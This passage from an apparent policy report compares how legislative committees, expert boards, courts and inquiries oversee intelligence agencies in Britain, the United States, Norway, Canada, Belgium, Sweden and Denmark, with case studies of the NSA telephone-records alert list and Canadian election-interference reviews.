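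Parliament can strengthen the committee when enough members want to. On 4 February 2026, the Commons ordered the government to release papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. The committee was to review proposed cuts to the papers on grounds of national security or international relations. Bennett reported in *PM cannot overrule committee on release of Mandelson papers, officials confirm* that officials then confirmed in writing that the prime minister could not overrule the committee's decisions. This gave the committee the final say over publishing these papers, which it does not have over its own reports.

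By May the committee had ruled on 337 documents. It also complained that the government was making other cuts without Parliament's permission and had withheld a vetting file (Paul, *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*). The committee could publicise that dispute, but it could rule only on what the government referred to it. Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told the chair in November that police had cleared more documents for release and that some might need the committee's review.

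### What a stronger committee can extract

The US intelligence committees have more resources and powers than Britain's. The Senate committee's staff had declined to 34 by 2007, but that was still more than twice the nominal staff of Britain's committee. The US committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for testimony or documents, and can write restrictions into the bills that authorise intelligence spending. The Senate also confirms the heads of the main agencies.

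In March 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after September 11. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. It concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogation techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. It also found that the CIA had held at least 119 detainees, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention.

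The published summary also reflects poorly on earlier oversight. The CIA told the committee's leaders about the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Most members learned of them four years later, on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the detention programme. The committee had extensive legal powers throughout, but could not use them on a programme most of its members did not know about.

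The study took almost six years. Republican members withdrew in 2009, after a criminal investigation by the Justice Department made it unlikely that CIA officers would agree to interviews. The staff relied on documents and records of earlier interviews, which critics called a serious flaw. The committee approved the report in 2012 by nine votes to six, mostly on party lines. When control of the Senate changed in 2015, the new chairman asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report, which remains secret.

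The most bitter dispute was over access to the records. The CIA had insisted that Senate staff read them in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up, after contractors had screened every document. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, told the Senate in March 2014 that about 920 documents or pages had disappeared from the system in 2010. She also accused the CIA of searching the committee's part of the network to learn how her staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported their findings. A CIA lawyer had already asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime.

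John Brennan, the CIA director, at first denied that his agency had hacked into Senate computers. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to charge either side. An overseer that works on the institution's computers therefore has to assume that the institution can watch it work. The committee also needed an inspector inside the executive to establish what had happened, although legislators often regard that kind of overseer as too close to the agencies.

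### The committee that did master a technology

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best counterexample to the view, which Rockefeller's letter seems to support, that legislators are good at politics but hopeless at engineering. Congress created the committee in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and power. The Commission's work was secret, highly technical and at the limits of scientific knowledge.

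The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes the committee's structure. It had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could belong to one party. There were no term limits, and members could join without giving up another committee, so few left. It averaged about 20 staff at a time when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks, and it could hire technical experts and consultants at salaries it set itself. The law also required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a duty that Congress extended to the Defense Department's nuclear work in 1954.

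Other senior legislators had less access. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971.

The committee could also act on what it knew. It handled all nuclear legislation for both chambers, and from 1951 certain decisions had to be submitted to it thirty days before they took effect, so that Congress could block them. (The Supreme Court ruled this kind of veto unconstitutional in 1983.) Observers credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. This record suggests that legislators with long service, good staff and guaranteed information can know enough to challenge specialists and sometimes overrule them, though it doesn't prove that the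 members understood reactor physics.

Atomic energy also offered members the electoral rewards that Zegart finds missing from intelligence, because it was glamorous and brought contracts to their states. Frontier AI may offer similar rewards, since its companies and data centres are in particular districts, and this matters for any proposal to have Congress oversee it.

But the members' interest in the technology also made them promoters of nuclear power, and they often pressed a cautious Commission to expand faster. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the Commission and the Pentagon, and by the influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the nuclear submarine programme, had over the committee. Another member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. According to Power Magazine, the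 Commission used the committee as protection against the White House.

In the 1950s the committee fought the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, for withholding information. But an overseer can demand every document and still share the agency's assumptions, because it may be reading them to check whether the programme is moving fast enough. As commercial reactors spread, critics asked about safety and waste, and some committee members began to share their doubts. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other committees took over parts of its jurisdiction, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

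The 9/11 Commission thought the existing intelligence committees lacked "the power, influence and sustained capability" for the job, Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) reported, and suggested a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Senate left the idea out of the reforms it adopted in October 2004. A new joint committee would need the same staff and access as the old one, without being responsible for the programme's success. It would also help to let other committees see enough of the evidence to disagree, since the old committee's monopoly on nuclear secrets left few people in Congress able to challenge it.

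## Expert committees appointed with cross-party consent

Several parties agree on the members of a cross-party expert committee, who serve fixed terms and report to parliament or the public. Like a legislative committee, it is independent of ministers, but its members do not face re-election.

One argument for expert committees is that members on fixed terms carry on working through elections, which interrupted parliamentary oversight of Britain's agencies for 200 days in 2024. This gives them longer to learn a difficult subject. They also have no constituents to look after, although many of the posts are part-time, so they may have less time for the work than one would expect. Parliament can choose them for their expertise, for example by looking for a computer scientist to fill a vacancy, whereas MPs bring whatever experience they gained before politics. If people from rival parties sign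 the same finding, each party's supporters have some reason to believe it.

Critics object that committee members are unelected, so they have little standing to decide whether a lawful programme justifies the loss of privacy or diplomatic trouble it causes. Most of these committees can only make recommendations. Few people in any country understand secret agencies, can get a security clearance and have no ties to the agencies, so parties are tempted to pick retired ministers and judges. The experts chosen are also often lawyers. Norway's committee has published enough about itself to test most of these objections.

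### Norway's EOS Committee

The EOS Committee takes its name from the Norwegian initials for intelligence, surveillance and security. By the early 1990s, journalists had repeatedly alleged that the security police spied on Norwegians for their political views. A government-appointed committee already oversaw the security police, but reporters, not the committee, uncovered the scandals. *Innst. 146 S*, a report by the scrutiny committee (Kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen) of Norway's parliament, the Storting, recounts that the Storting voted unanimously in June 1993 to create an overseer of its own. In 1996 a separate inquiry, the Lund Commission, confirmed many of the allegations. When the Storting later gave people a right to see their old files, 12,764 applications arrived.

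The Storting elected the first members of the EOS Committee in March 1996. In its account of its own history, the committee emphasises that parliament now chose the overseer and that the remit now included foreign intelligence, which no outside body had examined before.

The Storting elects the EOS Committee's seven members for up to four years and can re-elect each once. Sitting legislators cannot serve, and neither can anyone who has worked for the services. Party groups propose the candidates with political backgrounds, and the Storting's administration finds the others. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), five members have political backgrounds, in different parties, and the other two have legal and technological expertise.

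So the committee is less expert than the label "expert committee" suggests. Evalueringsutvalget (2016), a panel that the Storting appointed to evaluate the committee, recommended cutting its politicians to four to make room for more specialists, but nine years later there were still five. The politicians do not seem to have made the committee partisan. None of the people the panel met thought that party politics affected the committee's judgements, and the former politicians said they did not discuss the work with their parties.

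The worry about a small circle is stronger. The panel thought it could be wrong in principle to appoint former ministers who had been responsible for the services, because they might have to judge their own decisions. Grete Faremo, who has chaired the committee since March 2025, is a former justice and defence minister, and her deputy, Kristin Krohn Devold, is a former defence minister. Faremo's predecessor, Astri Aas-Hansen, left in February 2025 to become justice minister, which put her in charge of the security police she had been overseeing. Former ministers know what to ask, and officials will find it hard to evade their questions. But someone complaining about surveillance from years ago may reasonably want to know whether a committee member was in office at the time.

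Membership is about 20% of a full-time job, and chairing the committee is about 30%. The panel had recommended a full-time chair. Much of the work consists of inspections, which the committee usually announces in advance. The law requires at least 13 a year, and in 2025 the committee carried out 18. Each inspection includes a briefing, mostly on subjects the committee has chosen. At the briefing, the committee also asks the service to disclose any errors the service has found in its own work. The committee can then search the service's systems directly, without telling the service what it is searching for. It can also summon current and former employees, who must give evidence.

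In 2025 the committee opened 26 cases on its own initiative and took up 38 complaints. The 2016 panel reviewed 100 cases of each kind and concluded that those the committee opened itself, often after noticing something during an inspection, were the most important for finding violations.

The committee's remit has some large gaps. It mainly reviews, after the fact, whether the services acted lawfully, and is not allowed to assess how effective they are or how they set priorities. It cannot demand a ministry's internal documents, which makes it harder to trace an unlawful practice back to a minister. It cannot order a service to do anything. The services and ministries also have the final say on what is secret, so the committee may uphold a complaint without being able to tell the complainant what happened.

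The committee also cannot see what the foreign intelligence service classes as "particularly sensitive information", such as the identities of its human sources and details of some operations abroad, until the service lifts that classification. The panel recommended giving the chair and deputy chair access, but the Storting kept the restriction in 2017. In Stortinget's *Representantforslag 63 L*, a bill to amend the committee's law, the sponsors objected that the panel's proposal would leave some members worse equipped than others. The objection is fair, but giving all seven members access would also have met it.

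Some of the committee's best work depends mainly on legal skill and patience. It recently read all of Oslo District Court's rulings from a limited period on secret surveillance in terrorism and espionage cases. It found that 91% of the security police's applications were for preventive work, which requires less suspicion than a criminal investigation. When the government proposed this power, it said the police would use it only "to a very limited extent". In each case the court appoints a lawyer to represent the target, who doesn't know about the case. These lawyers raised no objection in 84% of cases, and none of their appeals succeeded. The percentages don't show whether the applications were sound or the lawyers were too timid, but they reveal a pattern that nobody would have noticed by checking one warrant at a time.

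Another finding depended on understanding a computer system. The foreign intelligence service can copy communications that cross Norway's border through fibre-optic cables. It may store metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, in bulk for up to 18 months, but it may store the content of messages only for specific targets and with a court's permission. In November 2025 the committee told the Storting that the service had been storing the subject lines of emails in bulk. A subject line travels in the same part of an email as the sender's address, so software can easily treat it as metadata, but it often reveals what the message is about. The service agreed that subject lines are content and that storing them in bulk was unlawful. The committee criticised the service for having too few safeguards and responding too slowly, and noted that its bought-in software did not fit its requirements.

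The committee was poorly equipped for this kind of work in 2016. Its staff was a head, five legal advisers, a social scientist and two administrators, and it was still advertising for someone with technical skills. By the end of 2025 it had 27 full-time staff and a technology department, according to its administrative report, *Årsrapport 2025* (EOS-utvalget, 2026). It spent 52.25 million kroner that year, or nearly £4 million, well over twice the 2024/25 budget of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. It has also asked the foreign intelligence service to include oversight tools in the cable system while it is still being built. The 2016 panel had argued that new collection methods should have automated checks from the design stage.

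Adding staff has a limited effect when the members are part-time. In 2016 Evalueringsutvalget found that the committee was already working at full capacity, and doubted that its oversight could grow much without a different model. The panel proposed removing security clearance cases from the committee's remit, with a separate study of whether another body should oversee them. The committee still handles these cases, and in 2025 it was also dealing with the cable system.

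Over its first twenty years, the committee's relationship with the services went from confrontation to trust. The panel saw no sign that the two were too close, though one of the panel's six members was a former head of the foreign intelligence service. The services' complaints are better evidence that the committee had not been captured, since services with a compliant overseer would have less to complain about. Some told the panel that the committee's reports dwelt on criticism and that it gave too much weight to privacy and legal protection.

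### Canada's privy councillors

Canada chose outsiders rather than legislators as overseers twelve years before Norway's committee began work. In 1981 a royal commission led by the judge David McDonald reported on wrongdoing by the security branch of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which had opened mail, broken into premises and burned down a barn. The commission recommended a civilian intelligence agency overseen by an independent council and a joint committee of Parliament. In 1983 a Senate committee led by Michael Pitfield argued against the parliamentary committee, expecting it to duplicate the independent council's work, change members too often and struggle to keep secrets.

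The law that created the Canadian Security Intelligence Service in 1984 therefore set up only the independent body, the Security Intelligence Review Committee. It had three to five members, who served terms of up to five years. They could not sit in either house of Parliament and had to be privy councillors, who swear an oath of secrecy and are mostly current or former ministers. The government could make an outsider a privy councillor in order to appoint him or her. The prime minister had to consult the leader of the opposition and the leader of every party with at least 12 MPs, but could then appoint members without their consent, whereas the Storting votes on its overseers.

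The committee could see everything the new service held except cabinet secrets, but it could not follow a case into other agencies. In 2002 the United States sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where he was tortured. A public inquiry found that the Americans had very likely relied on inaccurate information from the Mounted Police, a force the committee had no power to review. In 2006 the inquiry recommended letting Canada's review bodies exchange information and investigate together.

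Consulting other party leaders about appointments did not protect the committee from embarrassment. Arthur Porter resigned as chair in 2011 after newspaper reports about his business dealings. Chuck Strahl, a former cabinet minister, resigned as chair in 2014 after reports that he had registered as a lobbyist for a pipeline company.

In 2019 Canada merged the committee with the office that reviewed its signals intelligence agency, creating the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. The new agency can review national security work anywhere in the federal government, including work that nobody had reviewed before, according to the EOS Committee's *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*. Its planners expected the secretariat to grow to more than 100 people. The agency decides what to publish after consulting the government, which has to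 go to court if it strongly objects.

Canada changed the oversight body's remit and staff size, but the prime minister still appoints outside experts rather than legislators to run it. By then Canada had also set up a separate committee of parliamentarians, so it had both of the overseers McDonald had wanted.

### Belgium and Sweden

Belgium has one main expert committee that reviews its intelligence services after the fact. Sweden divides this work between a commission for the police and security service and an inspectorate for foreign intelligence.

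| | Belgium: Standing Committee I | Sweden: Commission on Security and Integrity Protection | Sweden: Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts; police and intelligence employees cannot serve | Chair and deputy with backgrounds as judges; party groups propose the rest | Chair and deputy with legal backgrounds; five current or former members of parliament |
| Link to government or parliament | Reports to parliament | Government appoints the members | Reports to the government |
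| What it reviews | Legality and effectiveness | Secret surveillance and the registration of personal data | Foreign intelligence, including signals intelligence |
| What it can do | Investigate on its own initiative, or when parliament or the government asks | Check a person's case on request; report suspected crimes to prosecutors | Have collection stopped and data deleted |

The Swedish inspectorate fits this category only partly, because some of its members may be sitting legislators, but it is a useful comparison with Norway's EOS Committee. The Norwegian panel thought the committee's tie to parliament prevented it from issuing binding decisions or reviewing effectiveness. Yet Belgium's committee also reports to parliament and reviews effectiveness, and the Swedish inspectorate can stop an operation even though it has politicians as members. Norway's limits therefore look more like choices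 than necessary features of a parliamentary overseer.

Belgium also shows how legislators and experts can divide the work. As of 2017, members of its parliamentary committee had chosen not to get security clearances, so they could not read secret files, but they could ask Standing Committee I to investigate.

An expert committee's lack of binding power may matter less if ignoring its recommendations is politically damaging. Denmark's expert board cannot force an intelligence service to change, but a service that rejects one of the board's recommendations must immediately refer the matter to its minister. If the minister also rejects the recommendation, the government has to notify parliament's intelligence committee, which makes the minister take responsibility for the refusal.

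### How the services respond

FRA, the EU's rights agency, also studied how expert bodies affect intelligence services, drawing on 72 interviews, most of them from December 2015 to July 2016. FRA reported that interviewees mostly thought expert oversight had helped the services develop or improve their internal safeguards. One overseer described working "behind the scene" to point out practices that seemed disproportionate or unnecessary. Some services invited overseers to watch them destroy data, or shared material that was not strictly part of the overseers' job. Interviewees called the relationship cooperative rather than adversarial.

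These findings come largely from people judging their own work. FRA could not interview anyone from an intelligence service. Overseers of various kinds gave nearly half of the interviews, and FRA lists 16 interviews with expert bodies. Campaigners and academics were more critical, and some questioned whether the overseers were really independent and called their published reports uninformative.

The sample covered Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. According to FRA's *Annex 1*, the agency picked them to include a variety of institutions and powers. Five of the seven had detailed laws on general surveillance of communications. The results may not hold in countries with weaker laws or no expert body. Only 16 interviews dealt with how oversight works day to day, and FRA considered them hard to generalise from. FRA acknowledges that the interviews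 record opinions and cannot establish that oversight caused any improvement. They are also ten years old, and FRA (2023) gathered no new data on the services' internal controls for its update.

The Norwegian panel partly fills the gap, because it did hear from the services. It found examples of services changing their procedures, rules and technical systems after criticism from the EOS Committee. This is better evidence than an overseer's own impression, although it comes from one small country with an unusually well-established committee.

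### Expert in the law or in the technology?

Lawyers dominated many of these bodies when FRA did its fieldwork. Britain's judicial commissioners had to have held high judicial office. According to FRA, Dutch law required most members of the review committee to have law degrees, and the committee's staff of 12 included one IT expert. Lawyers are well suited to deciding whether a warrant was valid, but they may not be able to tell whether a computer system complies with it. Overseers told FRA that they sometimes needed help from outside specialists. FRA found that the secrecy of the work can discourage them from asking for it.

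The Norwegian panel recommended that the committee get most of its specialised technical skill from staff and hired experts, but that at least one member have a strong technical background. Members who cannot follow a technical explanation have to trust whoever gives it, whether the service or their own staff.

One test of a committee's expertise is whether its published findings include any that a good lawyer could not have reached from the paperwork alone. A good lawyer could have produced the EOS Committee's study of the Oslo court rulings that way, but the finding about email subject lines required someone to know what was actually in the database and compare it with what the law allowed. If all of a committee's findings concern missing signatures, late deletions and decisions by the wrong official, it may be expert only in the law. A second test is whether the committee's own staff can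 search the institution's systems, and check that the results are complete, without relying on the institution's engineers.

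## Cases in which several overseers examined the same secret matter

Most overseers work on matters that no other overseer has examined, so when one finds a problem and another does not, the reason may be that they looked at different things. Occasionally several bodies examine the same secret matter, which makes them easier to compare. The best-documented example is the collection of Americans' telephone records by the National Security Agency (NSA).

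### The American telephone-records programme

The NSA began collecting telephone call records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government applications in secret and renewed the orders about every 90 days. Certain telephone companies sent the agency nearly all their call records, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

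As its main safeguard, the court let analysts search the records only with a number for which NSA officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. A search returned every number in contact with the first one, then usually the contacts of those contacts, and occasionally a third round. The President's Review Group, a panel of five experts whom Barack Obama appointed in 2013, calculated that if each number had 100 contacts, three rounds would take in about a million numbers, so the choice of starting number mattered a great deal.

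Several overseers were responsible for checking that the NSA followed this rule. The Justice Department had to review a sample of the agency's justifications for its searches, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*. The court required a compliance report with every application for renewal. The intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers of Congress received regular reports and briefings, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 1631, the FISA Improvements Act* (2013).

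For more than two and a half years, none of the overseers noticed that an automated system was breaking the court's rule every day. Before the court became involved, the NSA had built an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared incoming telephone records with the list and notified analysts of any match. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which Judge Reggie Walton issued on 2 March, the list held 17,835 numbers on 15 January 2009, of which only 1,935, or about 11%, had met the legal standard. The software did not trace the contacts of unapproved numbers, but the court had forbidden even comparing those numbers with the records.

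The problem came to light after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 where the alert list was discussed. They emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood how the list worked, as the U.S. government (2009) explained in a memorandum to the court. Six days later, the government notified the court of the violation.

The department's samples were unlikely to reveal the problem, because they covered the reasons NSA staff had recorded for approving numbers, while the software also searched with unapproved numbers. The court relied on the NSA's description of the list, which was wrong. In August 2006 the agency reported that every foreign number on the list had met the standard. An NSA lawyer had circulated a draft of that report and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected the error, and the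 agency repeated it in every report until December 2008.

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that the people who reviewed the draft had understood its terms differently. He added that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was obeying the court.

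Walton was less sympathetic to the agency's legal explanation. Some NSA staff had apparently believed that the restrictions covered only "archived" data, not records on their way into the archive. He wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would let the agency decide when the rule applied.

There were other violations. In April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed its software, but one analyst failed to install the new version. That winter two analysts used another 280 unapproved numbers. Alexander ordered a review of the whole system in January 2009, and it uncovered a second automated tool that had been breaking the rule since 2006.

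Walton let the collection continue because the government insisted it was vital to national security. But he barred analysts from searching the records for intelligence without the court's approval in each case, except where lives were in imminent danger. He lifted the restriction in September 2009, after the NSA had finished its review and proposed stricter rules. Homan and Kincaid (2014) note that the agency told the court about several more instances of mishandling that month.

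### Was the programme useful?

Walton also wanted to know what the programme had achieved. By early 2009 the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports based on it, and the government pointed to three preliminary investigations that had followed. He replied that merely opening an investigation did not seem particularly significant. The public could not debate the programme until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it to the press.

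The government then listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which its surveillance had contributed. The list also covered a separate programme that collected the communications of foreigners abroad, and some supporters of the telephone programme cited the total as if it applied to both.

Two senior senators disagreed about how much the NSA's telephone records programme had helped to stop terrorism. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said at a hearing on 31 July 2013 that he had read the NSA's classified list of cases and that it did not show "dozens or even several terrorist plots" that the programme had helped to stop. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, wrote that October that the programme had played a role in stopping roughly a dozen plots. Emptywheel's *On the 12th Day of Christmas, the NSA Gave to Me* quotes and disputes her claim. The Washington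 Times (2013) reported that Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, conceded to Leahy in the same month that the true number was one or perhaps two.

In November the Senate Intelligence Committee called the programme effective and lawful, and said that officials had promptly reported and remedied any violations. The government reported the alert list promptly once its lawyers understood it, but by then the NSA had been breaking the rule since 2006. The committee was not unanimous, and one member had told the Senate in July that they had opposed the practices in every way the secrecy rules allowed (Congressional Record, 2013).

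The President's Review Group reported in December 2013 that the NSA had searched with 288 numbers in 2012 and sent the FBI 12 tips. It concluded that the information was "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained it in time with conventional court orders. It also questioned the programme's usefulness for ruling out suspects' American contacts, because the NSA had only some of the records of a few companies.

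The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) a month later. The board is the nearest American equivalent to a cross-party expert committee. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. For the report, the members received classified briefings and documents and watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA. They examined the 12 cases on the government's list that involved telephone records, asking what the records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same result with a narrower search.

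| How the records might help | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping to set priorities in a fast-moving investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
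| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

The board and the Intelligence Committee were partly answering different questions. The board thought a programme that affected nearly every American had to achieve something less intrusive methods could not, so it gave little credit for information the FBI already had. Someone who asked only whether the records were ever helpful could answer yes from the same cases. Feinstein's figure is harder to defend, because it probably came from these 12 cases, and the board knew of none in which the records had directly helped to disrupt a plot.

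The reviewers also disagreed about the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. At least fifteen judges had accepted it as the basis for the programme, but a majority of the board did not. They objected that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the statute did not authorise the NSA to collect anything. They also found that the court had approved the programme in 2006 without a written explanation, and that no judge published one until August 2013. The board's two Republican members dissented. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the majority about the statute, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

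The judges had heard only from the government's lawyers. Former members of the court told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that this was fine for individual warrants, but that they would have made better decisions about whole new programmes if somebody had argued the other side. Although the judges were independent of the executive, they had nobody to point out what the government's application had left out.

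### Foreign interference in Canadian politics

From late 2022, Canadian news organisations published leaked intelligence about Chinese interference in the 2019 and 2021 federal elections. Four reviewers examined the subject over the next two years or so. The first was David Johnston, a former governor general, whom Prime Minister Justin Trudeau appointed as a special rapporteur. The country's expert overseer, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), began its study in March 2023. The committee of parliamentarians and a public inquiry under Justice Marie-Josée Hogue also investigated.

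In Policy Options, Vincent Rigby, a former national security adviser to the prime minister, compares Johnston's and Hogue's conclusions. Both found that the two elections were sound overall, that some leaks were misleading out of context, and that the government had handled intelligence poorly in places. Hogue added that interference might have affected a very small number of local contests.

That agreement is useful because the two had different political standing. Opposition parties considered Johnston too close to Trudeau, and he resigned within weeks of reporting. The parties in the House of Commons had agreed on Hogue's appointment, so her similar conclusions were harder to dismiss as a favour to the government.

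NSIRA's *Review of the dissemination of intelligence on People's Republic of China* (2024) had the narrower purpose of determining whether intelligence had reached the officials and ministers who needed it, and left others to assess how they used it. NSIRA examined about 17,000 documents, held 14 interviews, and searched the operational database of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) directly.

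This close look at the files uncovered details that a broader inquiry might have missed. In October 2019 CSIS circulated a paper on suspected Chinese support for a candidate. Ten days later, after a conversation with the national security adviser, the director of CSIS recalled it and asked recipients to destroy their copies. When NSIRA asked why, the director and the director's office could remember only that the adviser had requested it. CSIS first briefed the prime minister directly on the case sixteen months after the election, although he may have heard about it from others.

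| Reviewer | Reported | Access and task | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Johnston | May 2023 | Secret intelligence and Cabinet papers; checked the leaked claims about the two elections | The elections were valid, but the government had serious shortcomings in passing on intelligence |
| NSIRA | 2024 | Direct access to CSIS's files, but not the full set of Cabinet papers; traced the flow of intelligence | Officials disagreed about what counted as interference and lost track of who had received intelligence |
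| Committee of parliamentarians | June 2024 | Secret documents and briefings; assessed the threat and the government's response | The response was too slow, and some parliamentarians had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states |
| Justice Hogue | January 2025 | Secret documents and sworn witnesses, with some hearings in public; examined interference and the government's response | Interference had not compromised the elections, and there was no evidence of traitors in Parliament |

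The last two rows contain the most serious disagreement. The committee based its statement about parliamentarians on intelligence reports and did not publish any names. Politicians and newspapers soon began talking about traitors. Two party leaders with security clearances then read the classified version. Elizabeth May of the Greens said it contained no list of disloyal MPs, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said it left him more alarmed.

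The Commons asked Hogue to look into the matter. She thought some parliamentarians' behaviour might be cause for concern, but found no evidence that any had conspired with foreign states against Canada. She also thought the committee had stated some findings more firmly than the intelligence justified. Rigby goes further in Policy Options, saying she debunked the committee's suggestion. He is well qualified to judge, but he was the prime minister's adviser during part of the period under review, and NSIRA criticised how that office had handled intelligence.

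The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Hogue could question officials about an allegation's reliability and source, whereas the committee relied more on the written reports. In one of its case studies, NSIRA found that early CSIS reporting had not clearly separated interference from ordinary political activity. It described a "grey zone" between the two, where officials who had read the same intelligence disagreed about whether it showed a threat. Even a careful reader of such reports could easily mistake a suspicion for an established fact.

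Something similar had happened in Canada in 2010, when the head of CSIS said publicly that the service suspected several politicians of being under a foreign government's influence. A Commons committee concluded that he had tarnished the reputations of politicians and of Chinese Canadians.

### A reversal in Denmark

In August 2020 Denmark's expert oversight board publicly accused the military intelligence service of giving it false information and withholding important information. The board, acting on material from one or more whistleblowers, also suggested that the service had unlawfully collected and shared data about Danes. The government removed the head of the service and several other officials from duty.

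The government then set up a commission of inquiry, led by a judge, to examine the same allegations. In December 2021 the commission cleared the service and its officials of the main accusations. Most of its report is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board had misread the evidence or the commission was too lenient. But the officials were fortunate to get a second review, since a board that reports to the public can damage careers long before anyone tests its findings.

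### What confounds the comparison

The reviewers in these cases often had different questions, so the cases do not show that expert boards are better overseers than legislators, or that judges are better than both. For example, NSIRA did not set out to judge the loyalty of MPs, so its review neither supports nor contradicts Hogue on that point.

They also had different access to Cabinet papers. Johnston saw a set of them, and in June 2023 the government offered NSIRA the same set. NSIRA asked for every Cabinet paper relevant to its own review, received no answer, and declined to use a selection made for Johnston. It was confident that it had enough evidence without the papers, but no outsider can check that.

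Later reviewers also benefit from hindsight and from earlier work. The American board began its study after the leak, when the government was declassifying documents and had listed its best cases. Walton had asked about the programme's value four years earlier, with much less information. Hogue could read what the committee of parliamentarians had written and see how the public had reacted. Reviewers' agreement is also weaker evidence when they have read one another's reports than when they have worked separately.

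Finally, matters that attract several reviews are unusual. A leak or a whistleblower prompted most of the reviews described here, so they reveal little about how overseers perform when nobody has raised an alarm. One exception is the alert list, which was discovered through a routine briefing.

Leahy and Feinstein belonged to the same party, chaired committees of the same chamber and could both see the classified evidence, but they disagreed about what the telephone records had achieved. The type of overseer therefore cannot fully explain what reviewers conclude. The alert list is stronger evidence of this, because the court, the Justice Department and the congressional committees are very different institutions, and all of them missed the problem. They depended on the NSA to describe its own system, and the NSA did not understand it.

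### The case for several overseers

The best argument for having several overseers is that they make different mistakes. The surveillance court could decide whether an application met the legal standard, but it had no good way to find out whether the programme caught terrorists. The American board could study the programme's results but could not order the NSA to stop it. A second body can also correct a false alarm, as Hogue did for Canada's parliamentarians. When people with different political ties reach the same conclusion, the public has more reason to accept it.

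These benefits depend on the overseers having separate sources of information. Three bodies that rely on the same inaccurate report are little better than one, and may be worse if their number gives people false confidence.

Having several overseers can still leave gaps, because a body can exist in law and do nothing. The American privacy board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, when the alert list was discovered and most of the arguments about it took place. Its first full-time chair took office days before the Snowden stories appeared, and in 2025 the president dismissed three of its members. A question can also go unexamined when each body assumes that it belongs to another.

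Duplication is easier to see. Canada's four reviewers all needed documents and explanations from the same few agencies, and the department that supports the prime minister was late in answering NSIRA. Canadian law requires NSIRA and the committee of parliamentarians to cooperate to avoid repeating each other's work unnecessarily. This requirement is sensible for collecting documents. But some repetition is the purpose of having two bodies, so it would be a pity if the requirement also discouraged them from checking each other's conclusions.

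The most serious drawback is that each overseer can excuse itself by pointing to the others. At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing in July 2013, the deputy attorney general defended the telephone programme by saying that all three branches of government helped to oversee it. The Senate Intelligence Committee cited the judges and the Justice Department as grounds for believing that it was lawful. Walton had written that the court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". Each assumed a reasonable division of labour, but for more than two years nobody had checked how the software worked. As a simple precaution, every overseer could list in its reports which facts it has verified itself and which it has taken on trust, and from whom.

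## Giving the overseer access and technical skill

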